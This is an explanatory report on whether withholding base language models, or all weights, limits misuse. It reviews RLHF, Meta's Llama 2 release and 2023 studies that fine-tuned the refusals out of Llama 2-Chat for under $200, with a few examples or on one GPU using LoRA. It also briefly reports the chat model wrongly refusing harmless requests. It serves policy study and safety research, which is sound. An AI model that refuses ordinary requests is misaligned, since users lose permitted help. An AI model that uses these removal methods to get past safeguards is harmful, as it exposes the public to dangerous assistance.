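# Withholding base models without safety fine-tuning: whether restrictions on publication can work

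## What is a base model, and what does safety fine-tuning add to it?

A base model is a large language model that has been pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions or refuse them. It continues whatever text a user gives it. Most people who use a chatbot use a tuned model, which a developer makes by training a base model further on instructions, conversations and judgments about good answers. Safety fine-tuning is the part of this further training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Some developers have published both kinds of model for anyone to download, as Meta did with Llama 2 in 2023. Some people argue that labs should at least withhold the base models. Others reply that this achieves little, because anyone who has a tuned model's files can train it to stop refusing, as several groups showed with Llama 2 that same year.

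### Pretraining, and what comes out of it

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the developer trains the model to predict each token from the tokens before it, using an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the web. The training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability it gives to the true next token. Formally, training minimises the sum of −log p(next token | preceding tokens) over the whole collection of text. Nobody marks passages as good or bad advice, so the model is trained to predict a chemistry textbook and a forum quarrel in the same way.

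Pretraining is the expensive stage. Touvron, Martin and colleagues report in *Llama 2* (2023) that Meta pretrained its models on 2 trillion tokens, and that the largest took about 1.7 million hours of computing time on specialised chips.

When a user types a question into a base model, the model produces a likely continuation of a document that begins with that question. The continuation may be an answer, another question, or a set of multiple-choice options. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from GPT-3, OpenAI's base model with 175 billion weights. The prompt was a request, in French, for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with three more writing assignments, including one for a story about a child whose imaginary friend lets him travel through time,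 presumably because writing assignments on the web often appear in lists. InstructGPT, the tuned model that OpenAI made from GPT-3, began a story in which the frog, lost and exhausted, goes looking for a time machine.

Ouyang and colleagues chose the prompt to illustrate this behavior, but they did not select among the outputs. GPT-3 could write about frogs, and a user could often get it to do so by wording the prompt more carefully, for instance by putting a few worked examples before the request. Paid labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to plain GPT-3's about 85 percent of the time, and to those of GPT-3 with worked examples about 71 percent of the time. Careful prompting therefore closed some of the gap, but far from all of it. A base model can already do most of what a tuned model can, but it is awkward to use.

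### From continuing text to following instructions, and then to refusing

OpenAI trained InstructGPT in three steps, and many later developers have used some version of this method. First, labelers wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, a step called instruction tuning or supervised fine-tuning. Next, labelers ranked several answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. Last, OpenAI trained the first model by trial and error to write answers that score well. The last two steps are called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

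For a prompt with one preferred and one rejected answer, developers train the reward model to minimise −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where r is the score and σ maps any number to the range between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred answer's score rises relative to the rejected one's. In the last step, developers train the language model to maximise the score minus a penalty, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the model it started from. Without the penalty, the language model tends to learn to produce odd text that the reward model scores highly and people dislike. The penalty also means that RLHF, by design, leaves the language model fairly close to where it began.

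All this took little data and little computing power. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for the demonstrations and 33,000 for the rankings. They report using 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computation to train the supervised model and 60 to train the RLHF model, which together is less than 2 percent of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. A petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that does a million billion operations per second. The proportion dates from 2022 and may not hold for current systems, because Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, find that gains in capability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training.

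None of the steps above specifically trains a model to refuse requests. InstructGPT mostly did what users told it to do, which Ouyang and colleagues call perhaps the greatest limitation of their models. They report that when a prompt explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT produced much more toxic text than GPT-3 did. A developer can teach a model to follow instructions without teaching it to refuse any. To teach refusal, the developer adds demonstrations in which the right answer is a refusal, and rankings that favor the safer answer.

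Developers sometimes train a model to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful requests, so that they can test what it could do for someone who had got past its refusals. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) call this a "helpful-only model" in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*. People can easily confuse it with a base model because neither has any refusal training, but a helpful-only model follows instructions, which makes it far more convenient for a person with bad intentions. Much of the worry about base models is therefore about what people can turn them into, such as helpful-only models.

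### What changes when a developer publishes the weights

Bowen and colleagues also distinguish two sources of refusals. Training can build them into the model's weights, or the company can run a second program on its servers that reads the requests or the answers and substitutes a stock reply when it detects something harmful. A user of a hosted chatbot usually cannot tell which one caused a refusal.

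A company has much less control over a model once it publishes the weights, the model's parameters, because anyone may then download, run and alter them. While the company keeps the weights on its own servers, users only exchange text with the model, and the company can monitor traffic, close accounts, tighten filters or withdraw the model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a recent case in which Anthropic found people using its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic banned and reported the accounts, and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. It could do this because every request passed through its own systems.

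Someone who has downloaded a model can run it on their own or rented hardware, where the developer can't see how they use it. They can also train it further on data they choose and share the altered copy. The developer may supply a filter with the weights, but the user decides whether to run it. Meta, for example, published sample code for screening the inputs and outputs of Llama 2. It also attached a licence and an acceptable use policy, which give it legal grounds to act against violators it can identify.

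A developer also cannot recall a published model. It can delete the download page, but existing copies remain. If somebody discovers a year later that the model is more dangerous than the tests suggested, or finds a cheaper way to strip its safeguards, the developer can act on the discovery only in its next model. The decision to publish therefore has to allow for methods that nobody has invented yet, which is hard to do through testing before release.

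Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on an open-weight model are "effectively meaningless". This is true almost by definition of filters around the model, since the user can leave them out. But openness alone doesn't make refusals in the weights meaningless, because every copy includes them and someone has to do some work to remove them. Experiments are needed to find out how much work that takes.

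Hosting a model does not make it safe. According to Bowen and colleagues, users can word prompts to get past the model's refusals, customers can fine-tune it through paid services whose checks researchers have repeatedly evaded, and someone can steal the weights. Unless the weights are stolen, though, the company can still notice misuse and respond.

### The Llama 2 release

Meta published Llama 2 in July 2023, and most of the early experiments on removing refusals used it. Touvron and colleagues describe models with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters (7B, 13B and so on). Meta released all except the 34B model, each as a base model, called Llama 2, and a tuned model, called Llama 2-Chat. Anyone who accepted the licence could use both for research or business.

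The base models came with no refusal training. Meta had also left its pretraining text mostly unfiltered, apart from dropping some sites with a lot of personal information about private individuals. Touvron and colleagues give three reasons for this: unfiltered text makes a model more useful for tasks such as detecting hate speech, heavy filtering can accidentally erase some demographic groups, and a model trained on unfiltered text needs fewer examples in safety fine-tuning. They therefore warned users of the base models to be particularly cautious and to do their own safety tuning before deploying them.

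The chat models got a great deal of safety training by the standards of the time, in a sequence that Touvron and colleagues set out in detail:

- Annotators wrote prompts that they expected to draw out unsafe answers, and then wrote the safe answer the model ought to give. In one of the published examples a user asks for a brutal roast with swearing, and the annotator's reply declines and offers constructive feedback instead. After a few thousand of these, Meta switched to RLHF.
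- Other annotators compared answers to risky prompts and chose the safest. Meta trained a separate reward model on these choices, next to the one for helpfulness, and gave the safety score priority on prompts it had tagged as risky.
- Meta had the model answer risky prompts with an added instruction to be safe and responsible, and then trained it to give the same answers without the instruction.

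Alongside the training, Meta ran red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave so that the developer can fix the problems they find. More than 350 people took part, including specialists in fields such as cybersecurity and election fraud. Over several rounds, the number of prompts per tester per hour that drew a violating answer from the 7B model fell from 1.8 to 0.45. Some tests concerned help with nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Touvron and colleagues call the findings from these tests marginal and say Meta mitigated them, but they give no figures.

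By Meta's own measures, the effect was strong. On a standard test of toxic output, the 70B base model produced toxic text in 24.6 percent of cases and the 70B chat model in 0.01 percent. The chat model was also somewhat overcautious. It wrongly refused only about one in two thousand ordinary prompts, but it did so much more often on harmless requests that Meta had worded to look dangerous, such as one for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet. All of these tests measure how the model behaves when the user has not changed its weights.

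Meta trained the 34B model in both base and chat forms and published its scores beside the others, but released neither form. The only explanation is a footnote in which Touvron and colleagues write that Meta is delaying the release "due to a lack of time to sufficiently red team". People on forums later retold this as a failure to meet Meta's safety standard. The footnote does not state that, and the published scores do not clearly support it: the 34B chat model gave toxic output in 0.02 percent of cases on the same test and had the best truthfulness score of the four. If Meta was concerned about refusals, it is also odd that it held back the 34B base model for lack of red teaming while publishing three base models with no refusals at all. Most likely, Meta wanted a chatbot that behaves well as delivered, and was not trying to stop people who modify it.

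Although Meta delayed the release of the 34B Llama 2 model, within about a month anyone could download weights that descended directly from it, with or without safety fine-tuning. On August 24, 2023, Meta published Code Llama, a family of programming models that included a 34B version. *Code Llama* (Rozière, Gehring and colleagues, 2023) explains that each model started from the Llama 2 weights of the same size, and that the 34B one was trained on another 500 billion tokens, 85 percent of them code. Meta released it as a base model for code, a version specialised in Python, and a version tuned on Llama 2's own instruction and safety data. None of these was the model Meta had withheld, since that much additional training changes a model a good deal.

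### Two rules

"Withholding models" can refer to two different rules. A narrow restriction lets a developer publish the weights of a tuned model but not those of the base model behind it. Under this rule, Meta would have released the three chat models in July 2023 and withheld the three base models. A broad restriction bars a developer from publishing any weights of a given model, base or tuned, so the public can use that model only through servers run by the developer or by companies it trusts. Meta treated the 34B model roughly this way for about a month, except that it offered the public no hosted version in the July release. Code Llama also shows that a broad restriction would have to specify whether "a given model" includes later models that start from its weights.

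The narrow restriction is attractive because most people want the tuned model anyway, and they could still download and adapt it. But it works only if people who have the tuned weights cannot cheaply turn them into a model that no longer refuses. The broad restriction does not depend on this, because nobody outside the developer would have any weights to alter. However, it would end nearly everything that people now do with open models, and it could still fail if weights were stolen or some developers did not comply. The questions are therefore whether the narrow restriction prevents anything and, if it does not, whether the broad one would prevent enough to justify what people would lose.

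## Why do some people say labs should not release base models, and what would be lost?

The case for withholding base models is short enough to set out as four premises:

1. A base model has no safeguards at all.
2. Publishing it spares a person who wants to misuse it even the small work of removing a tuned model's safeguards.
3. The developer cannot undo the release.
4. A developer is responsible for how its models behave as shipped.

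If these four claims hold, a lab that publishes weights should publish only the tuned model's weights, which is the narrow restriction. All four are at least partly true, but much of the argument applies equally to the tuned weights that the lab would still publish.

### How well the premises hold up

A base model has no refusal training, but it can have other safeguards. A developer can keep dangerous material out of the pretraining text, although Meta mostly chose not to with Llama 2. Base models are also awkward to use, which slows down people with bad intentions as much as anyone else, but this protection is unintentional and may be shrinking. Meta published Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 as both a base and a tuned model. In *Llama Llama-3-405B?*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a user who found that the base model wrote coherent text by default, even from short prompts, which base models usually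 struggle to do.

The claim about saved work is much weaker. Someone who downloads a base model has no refusals to remove, but has to train it to follow instructions or learn to prompt it skilfully. The tuned model already follows instructions, so someone who downloads it only has to remove the refusals, which one group did to the largest Llama 2-Chat model in 2023 for under $200. For most purposes, starting from the tuned model is probably less work. Once one person has altered it, anyone can share the copy. Publishing the base model does save effort for someone who can't modify a model and wouldn't look for a modified copy, but that person is unlikely to get much out of a base model.

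Zvi Mowshowitz worries about the consequences of publishing ever stronger models, but he welcomed the Llama 3.1 base model. He reasoned that since Meta was publishing the weights anyway, its safety measures would not last, so people might as well have the base model too.

Nobody seriously disputes that release is irreversible. In a comment to the NTIA, a US government agency, OpenAI quotes its earlier explanation for offering GPT-3 only through an API, a hosted service that other programs can call. It was hard to predict what people would do with the model, and OpenAI could not adjust access to a published model if it turned out to have harmful uses. This is a good reason to delay publication, because a developer that withholds a model can still release it later. But releasing a tuned model is equally irreversible. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report that proposes stricter conditions for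 riskier releases, says this of open-weight models in general, and adds that people can get past the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning. A developer that has released the tuned weights therefore keeps very little control by withholding the base model.

A lab's responsibility for defaults matters even if people can easily remove safeguards, because many people who run a model never alter it and can do harm by accident. In his 2023 essay *LLMs are computing platforms*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert worried less about a hacker generating hate speech on his own machine than about someone deploying a model that children could prompt to say awful things. Putting a base model into a children's app would be a stupid mistake, and a lab could make that mistake harder by publishing only the tuned model.

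Meta had some experience of this with Galactica, a model for scientific text that it offered as a public demo in 2022. Ross Taylor, who worked on Galactica, wrote that the team had assumed good faith and thought it could share the base model "warts and all" with four disclaimers about invented answers (quoted in Willison, 2023). Journalists then asked the model about things outside science, and Taylor wrote that the plan "didn't work".

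Galactica, however, was a demo that anybody with a browser could try. Downloadable weights mostly reach developers, who build something around them. Touvron and colleagues told those developers to do safety testing and tuning for their own application even when they started from Llama 2-Chat. Releasing a tuned model alongside the base model, with a plain warning on the base model, probably prevents most accidents of this kind. Responsibility for defaults is the best reason for the narrow restriction in particular, but it concerns carelessness, and most people who want to withhold base models are worried about malice.

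Lambert ended up endorsing something close to the narrow restriction, though he wrote that he had not set out to. He compared language models to the layers of the internet, where companies that supply electricity or network connections moderate very little and sites such as YouTube moderate a lot. He thought a base model is close to infrastructure and has to be unfiltered to be useful, whereas a chat model is something users interact with directly. He therefore expected companies to one day offer their strongest base models only through an API and publish the weights of chat models with moderately heavy filters. He had no objection to releasing the models of 2023 without filters.

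A reader then asked in the comments whether Lambert had allowed for how cheaply people can undo a chat model's safety training. He replied that this seemed to be "a big missing part of my argument", and later concluded that safety measures would have to go into the service around a model, because they are hard to preserve in the weights. If safety measures in published chat weights don't last, his arrangement withholds the base model but releases a chat model that people can easily make just as dangerous.

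### The protest at Meta

In September 2023 Holly Elmore organised a protest outside Meta's office in San Francisco. In her announcement, *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)* (Elmore, 2023), she argued that Meta's models were unsafe because anyone could remove the safety measures once the weights were public. According to insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023), the protesters demanded that Meta stop all public release of its model weights, which this report calls a broad restriction.

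A critic commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation* said it was misleading to talk about removing safety measures, because Meta had also published base models, which have none. Elmore answered that she had not realised this and had taken the framing from research on stripping safety fine-tuning. She said she would change her wording where possible to add that releasing the base model was bad too, but the announcement itself still mentions only the removal of safety measures. Another commenter accepted the critic's point but thought that the tuned models were arguably the most dangerous, because people can more easily direct them towards a specific goal, and that publishing them was therefore "particularly egregious".

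The critic was right that in 2023 a person who wanted a Llama 2 model without refusals could download one from Meta, and no experiment was needed to show this. But this does not show that publishing the base models was a mistake. If tuned models are more dangerous because they are easier to direct, releasing only the chat models would have withheld the less dangerous models. If a person with some skill can tune a base model until it is just as easy to direct, the two are about equally dangerous, and withholding one of them still achieves little.

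Much of the disagreement in the thread was about future models. One reader argued that Meta's models trailed those of the leading labs, so publishing them might do little harm and would help safety research. Someone replied that there were good points on that side, but thought the biggest problem was that Meta would continue the policy with more powerful models. Meta has not given up the policy, and in August 2026 it announced a new focus on open-weight models, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026).

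Simon Lermen and colleagues, one of the groups that removed the refusals from Llama 2-Chat in 2023, reached the same position as the protesters. They summed up their message as "if you can't limit the behavior, you need to limit the distribution". That rule applies to chat models as well as to base models, whose behavior nobody has tried to limit, because Lermen and colleagues found that Meta's safety training did not limit the chat models' behavior once other people had the weights. A narrow restriction, on base models alone, would still let Meta publish the chat models' weights. Lermen and colleagues instead asked Meta to reconsider publishing powerful models at all, and did not single out base models.

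### What people do with base models

Some of the people who first published large base models gave safety as a reason. In 2021, EleutherAI, a group of volunteers building an open model similar to GPT-3, argued that some important safety research requires large pretrained models, and that people without much money had no access to any. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, requires the weights. Some abilities worth studying, such as learning a task from a few examples in the prompt, become noticeable only in large models.

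EleutherAI was confident that a model of this size would not be catastrophic, because GPT-3 already existed and no catastrophe had followed. But it said it would not release a model with a quadrillion parameters, roughly 5,700 times as many as GPT-3, because nobody could know what such a model could do.

The group also thought that withholding was futile. It expected the most dangerous 1 percent of actors to cause more than 99 percent of the damage, and it thought well-funded actors could train their own models once OpenAI had shown that the method worked. By EleutherAI's account, OpenAI itself expected a lead of about six months at best. This argument depends on the most dangerous actors also being well funded. It leaves out small groups that could never train a large model but can download one, and these are the actors that critics of open weights tend to worry about.

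The argument from experience is better, but it covers only models that are no more capable than ones people have already used for a while. It does not support publishing the strongest model in the world on the day its developer finishes it, and EleutherAI did not claim that it did. People can also accept the research argument and still want some limit on which models are published. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* takes this position. Its author thinks open weights help safety research somewhat more than they help AI research in general, but expects many deaths if developers publish models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons.

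More recent work gives an idea of what researchers learn from base models. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, took the base model of Llama 3.1, in sizes of 8 and 70 billion parameters, and compared it with four tuned models that developers had made from it. Meta had made one of these. The other three came from Tulu, a public tuning recipe whose makers started from Meta's published weights. (The first author of the Tulu paper is the same Nathan Lambert who had suggested in 2023 that companies might have to withhold their strongest base models.)

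West and Potts asked each model for a random whole number between 0 and 10 until they had 1,500 usable answers. The base models chose each number fairly equally, with a mild preference for 7. The tuned models preferred 7 strongly, and Meta's own tuned model chose it most of the time. By a standard measure, the tuned models were about ten or more times further from a uniform distribution than the base models. When West and Potts asked for ten numbers in a row, the tuned models' totals were more even, and three of the larger tuned models were slightly closer to uniform than the base model. But they achieved this by avoiding repeats, as people do when they try to look random. A truly random list of this length most often has three repeats, as the base models' lists did, while the tuned models' lists most often had none.

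They then had the models play two games in which a predictable player loses. In rock paper scissors, a player who picks each move with probability 1/3 breaks even against any opponent. In hide and seek with seven hiding places, a player who picks at random escapes six times out of seven. The opponent was a program that had access to the probability the model gave each move and always acted against the most likely one. The table gives West and Potts's figures for the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

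| Game and model size | Perfectly random player | Base model | Best tuned model | Worst tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock paper scissors, 8B | 0 | −21.6 | −25.4 | −40.1 |
| Rock paper scissors, 70B | 0 | −15.0 | −21.3 | −50.1 |
| Hide and seek, 8B | 71.4 | 33.8 | −13.0 | −55.2 |
| Hide and seek, 70B | 71.4 | 51.0 | 6.2 | −38.0 |

The base model did best in every case, by a little in the first game and by a lot in the second. Tuned models also became more predictable after winning or tying a round.

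In the last experiment, three models each wrote short poems on four everyday topics, and paid readers compared the poems in pairs. Readers judged the base model's poem the most original on all four topics but never the most pleasant. Their overall preference correlated with pleasantness and hardly at all with originality. Developers commonly tune models on this kind of preference, which may explain the difference.

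These results are fairly small. Ordinary software produces better random numbers than any of the models, as West and Potts acknowledge, and four poetry contests are not many. They also note that losing skill at unpredictable play might be good for safety, since people use such strategies against opponents and sometimes to deceive them. I would take the loss of comparisons more seriously. People outside the labs can find out what tuning does to a model only if they can examine it before and after, and a narrow restriction would keep them from examining the untuned version.

 

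Developers also start from base models when they want a model for another language or a specialised task, as Meta did on a large scale with Code Llama. Meta hoped that outsiders would do similar work, and Touvron and colleagues wrote that openness would let the community reproduce tuned models and keep improving their safety. For a small change, the tuned model is often the better starting point because it already follows instructions. But a team adding a language has to train on a lot of plain text, which is likely to undo some of the tuning, and the team would then have to redo it. Under a narrow restriction such teams could still work from the tuned weights, but the work would be harder and their models would retain some of another company's choices about tone and refusal.

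### Who gets the full model

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, makes a political argument for publishing models in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a response to proposals to license the development of powerful models. He says nobody can guarantee that people will never use a general-purpose model for harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. In his view, a government that insists on such a guarantee therefore has to deny people access to the model itself and allow them only a restricted service, such as ChatGPT.

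The people who still have the full model then have a large advantage. They can fine-tune it, study its internal workings, change its weights and use it to build better models. Howard argues that if AI becomes very powerful, everyone who cares about money or power will try to get a full model, by spending about $100 million to train one or by theft, bribery and blackmail. Rich organisations and criminals would end up with full models, and everybody else would have the restricted service. He would rather regulate risky uses and require companies to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure.

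Howard's argument depends on defenders being able to keep up with attackers when both have the same model. He points out that most people are not bad and would use the models to create and protect. That is reassuring about harms that take many people, but less so about a harm that one person can cause and others cannot quickly repair. His argument about the concentration of power is stronger, because this is a real drawback of any rule that leaves a few companies with the only full copies. In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Ben Brooks made the related objection that AI companies were converging on a policy of publishing only models weaker than their best.

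This is mostly an argument against the broad restriction. Under the narrow one, the public would still have the tuned weights and could fine-tune, inspect and change them, which covers nearly everything on Howard's list. Both the harm and the benefit of the narrow restriction are therefore modest, because the more people can do with tuned weights, the less it matters that they lack the base model.

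### Access for vetted researchers

A lab could also withhold a base model from the public but give it to researchers it has vetted. Meta did something like this with the first LLaMA model, which it reserved for researchers. The think tank CFG suggests in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that developers might in future share some weights only with verified users for approved purposes. Lambert likewise wanted researchers outside the companies to have access to the most powerful models.

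How much research this would save depends on the kind of access researchers get. West and Potts needed the models' text and the probabilities behind it, and a hosted service could provide both. They would probably accept this, since they write that their work does not imply that labs should make "large and untested base models" available to the public. Interpretability researchers need the weights, and each copy a lab shares adds to the risk of a leak.

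Somebody also has to choose the researchers, which Lambert calls the "biased vetting problem" in *LLMs are computing platforms*. A company that vets researchers itself has a reason to favour people who are unlikely to embarrass it. An independent body might be fairer, but it would still find it easier to approve a professor at a well-known university than the researchers with few resources whom EleutherAI wanted to help. The programmer who blogs as antirez describes the same difficulty in computer security, where maintainers of open-source software who are not in a lab's access programme miss bugs they could have found, while attackers find ways to use frontier models or train open ones for the purpose.

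Vetting also works badly for unexpected uses. A committee that approves safety research may not know how to judge a request to use a base model for writing poetry. Yet West and Potts cite the editors of *I Am Code*, a popular book of AI poetry, who say that the poems get worse with newer, more heavily tuned models. Vetting also doesn't help people who want to publish what they build. The makers of Tulu could have studied Llama 3.1's base model under a research agreement, but they could hardly have released their tuned versions without Meta's permission. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* lists outside oversight and less centralised control among the advantages of open release. Vetted access can provide some oversight, but it leaves control with whoever runs the vetting.

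Vetted access makes most sense alongside a broad restriction, where it would preserve some research that would otherwise stop. With a narrow restriction, vetting would stop very few people with bad intentions, because anyone the lab turned down could download the tuned model and train the refusals out of it.

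## What did the attempts to strip safety fine-tuning from Llama 2 find?

In the autumn of 2023, three groups of researchers reported in four papers that they had trained the refusals out of Llama 2's chat models. They altered only tuned weights, so their results are a fair test of the narrow restriction, under which Meta would have published those weights and withheld the base models.

### Why the BadLlama team changed its method

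Pranav Gade spent the summer of 2023 in a scholars' programme in AI alignment, looking for cheap ways to undo safety training. Gade, Ladish and Lermen (2023) write in *unRLHF* that they expected Meta to publish only the tuned versions of Llama 2. Gade therefore began by trying to turn a tuned model back into something like a base model, which can produce a wider range of text. He practised on Alpaca, a 7B model that other researchers had tuned from Meta's first LLaMA.

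This attempt cost about $50 and worked badly. The results depended heavily on the training setup, the quality of the text varied a lot, and the model often repeated itself. Even if the attempt had gone well, the resulting model would have been as awkward to use as any other base model.

On July 18 Meta surprised the team by publishing the base models too. That removed any need for a rough copy of a base model, but the originals would have needed more training before they were much use. So Gade started from Llama 2-Chat, which already followed instructions, and trained it to stop refusing, which doesn't require the base models.

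*BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of the 13B Llama 2 chat model altered to remove its safety fine-tuning. The training cost less than $200 in rented computing time, and *unRLHF* puts it at about $160. The team did not release the weights, the training data or the details of the method.

The first test used AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful instructions. Llama 2-Chat 13B refused 99 percent of them and BadLlama refused 2.1 percent. A person who gets a refusal can ask again. When the team gave BadLlama three tries at each instruction, it complied with every one at least once, while Llama 2-Chat still refused 98.7 percent.

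The team thought AdvBench was too narrow and wrote its own test, RefusalBench, with 783 harmful requests in seven categories such as cybercrime, harassment and weapons. Three contractors judged the answers without knowing which model had written them, and disagreed on only 3 percent. Llama 2-Chat almost always refused. BadLlama followed about 99.5 percent of the requests in most categories, and 90 percent of the hate speech requests.

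The contractors also judged a third model, which someone else had published after tuning the 13B base model without safety training. At the time, it was the highest-ranked unrestricted model of its kind on a public leaderboard. It followed 60 to 80 percent of the requests, depending on the category. According to rougher overall figures in the earlier post, the model tuned from the base answered about 64 percent of harmful prompts and BadLlama about 90 percent. BadLlama's figure is probably lower there than in the paper because Gade and colleagues counted only helpful answers in the post, whereas in the paper they counted every answer that followed the instruction.

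This comparison is weak evidence that someone who wants a model without refusals would do better to start from the tuned model than from the base. The team compared only one model of each kind, and the two sets of developers used different data, so it is unclear how much the starting point mattered. But the comparison is good evidence that the tuned model is no worse a starting point, and the narrow restriction can only work if the tuned model is much worse.

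BadLlama also kept nearly all of Llama 2-Chat's general ability. On eight standard tests, it scored slightly lower than Llama 2-Chat on most and slightly higher on one.

### One GPU for the largest model

Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, removed the refusals from all three sizes of the model that Meta had published, including the 70B version, which is much larger than the 13B. They spent less than $200 on each and used a single GPU, the kind of specialised chip developers use to train these models.

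Memory is the main obstacle with a model this size, because ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every weight. LoRA avoids most of the work. Each layer of a language model multiplies its input x by large matrices of weights, and for one such matrix W the output is h = Wx. LoRA leaves W as it is and adds a small correction:

h = Wx + BAx

Training changes only A, which has just a few rows, and B, which has just a few columns. If W has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it contains 64 million numbers. If A has 10 rows and B has 10 columns, together they contain 160,000 numbers, or 0.25% as many. The group also stored the fixed weights at lower precision so that the whole 70B model fitted on one GPU.

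The method's correction is a small file that anyone who already has the model could download and attach like a plug-in. Lermen and colleagues did not release theirs, and like the BadLlama team, they withheld the data and the exact method.

The table gives their results for the 70B model. They revised the RefusalBench counts in 2024, so it shows both versions.

| Test of the 70B model | Llama 2-Chat | After fine-tuning |
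|---|---|---|
| RefusalBench, refusals out of 783 (2023 version) | 618 | 3 |
| RefusalBench, refusals out of 783 (2024 version) | 744 | 5 |
| AdvBench, refusals out of 520 | nearly all | 5 |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects, share correct | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| HellaSwag, a common-sense test, share correct | 0.82 | 0.83 |

The small gains on the last two tests are probably not meaningful, but they rule out a large loss in performance. The group removed the refusals without making the model noticeably worse at anything these tests cover.

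Llama 2-Chat was less robust than its refusal rate suggests, even before the fine-tuning. Lermen and colleagues used a simple prompting trick to get the unmodified model to answer at least half of the AdvBench instructions. They also tried a few automatically generated jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its refusals, but these often failed or distorted the answer. Fine-tuning was more dependable, and the same simple trick eliminated the few refusals that remained after it.

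### What a refusal count measures

Lermen and colleagues counted refusals mainly with a program that searched each answer for stock phrases such as "I cannot fulfill your request". This is quick, but it misses refusals worded differently. A person also read the altered model's answers on RefusalBench, which raised the 2023 count from 3 to 4. No one did this for the unaltered model, which may be why its count rose by 126 in the later version of the paper, though they do not explain the change. The higher figure is more believable, since the contractors in the BadLlama study found that the 13B chat model refused almost everything. If it is right, the 2023 version understated how much the fine-tuning had changed the model.

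A more serious limitation is that the test counts any answer without a refusal as compliance, even if the answer is wrong, vague or irrelevant. It measures how often the model refuses, not how useful its answers are. Exam scores show that the model kept its general knowledge, but they do not show that it can give useful practical help, since a person can pass a multiple-choice biology exam and still lack the skills for laboratory work.

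The BadLlama team also asked an evaluator to rate each answer as completely unhelpful, moderately helpful or very helpful. BadLlama's average rating was between moderately and very helpful, and the model tuned from the base model was rated moderately helpful. Rating helpfulness catches answers that seem to comply but dodge the question. But the ratings were one person's opinion on a three-point scale, and a confident answer about an unfamiliar subject is easy to mistake for a correct one.

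The tests are also less varied than their size suggests. AdvBench contains 24 versions of one question about bombs and leaves out biological weapons. For RefusalBench, the researchers wrote some requests and had GPT-4 produce about ten variations on each, so the 783 requests come from roughly 80 ideas. This matters little when a model complies with nearly everything, but 99.6 percent is not a precise estimate of how it would respond to harmful requests in general.

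There is better evidence that the loss of refusals extends to subjects outside the training. In 2024 Lermen and colleagues also tested their altered model on 103 requests about copyright, which their fine-tuning had not covered, and it refused only about a dozen. Many of the requests were fairly harmless, so this test is weak by itself, but the next study included a much stronger one.

### A hundred examples

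Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, tested how little training would be enough to remove the safety fine-tuning. They used 100 harmful questions with answers, and about one hour on one GPU. By their count, Meta had used about 100,000 examples to make the chat models safe.

The researchers attacked tuned models instead of base models partly to show that existing safety measures were inadequate. They also thought a tuned model is easier to misuse because it already follows instructions.

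Yang and colleagues asked the models 200 questions about illegal activity, hate speech and malware, three subjects they had left out of the fine-tuning. The original 7B and 13B chat models answered none of the questions. After the fine-tuning, the 7B model answered 98.5 percent and the 13B model 99.5 percent. A program sorted some of the answers and a person checked the rest, because models sometimes begin with a refusal and then help anyway. After fine-tuning on only 50 examples, the 13B model answered 93 percent of the questions, and after 500 it answered all of them.

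Yang and colleagues did the same to six models from four other organisations. The models had answered between 8 and 25.5 percent of the questions beforehand, and all six answered at least 98 percent afterwards.

The training examples were in English and each had one question and one answer, but the effect carried over to other languages and longer conversations. When the group translated the 200 questions, the altered 13B model answered 98.5 percent of them in Chinese and 92.5 percent in French. The original model had answered about 19 percent in each language, so Meta's safety training had not carried over perfectly. In 28 of 30 test conversations, the altered model still gave unsafe answers at the second exchange.

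Removing the safety fine-tuning changed the models' ordinary abilities very little. Averaged over six standard tests, the 7B model's score went from 47.2 to 47.3 and the 13B model's from 55.8 to 55.1. The 13B model's largest loss was in school mathematics, where it fell from 43.1 to 40.6. Two human raters judged 76 percent of the 13B model's answers to the test questions extremely harmful. Their ratings measure how alarming the answers were to read, but not whether anyone could have acted on them.

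### Ten examples, and harmless ones

The fourth study came out within a day of *Shadow Alignment*. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat 7B on as few as ten examples. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose weights OpenAI has never published, through the company's paid service.

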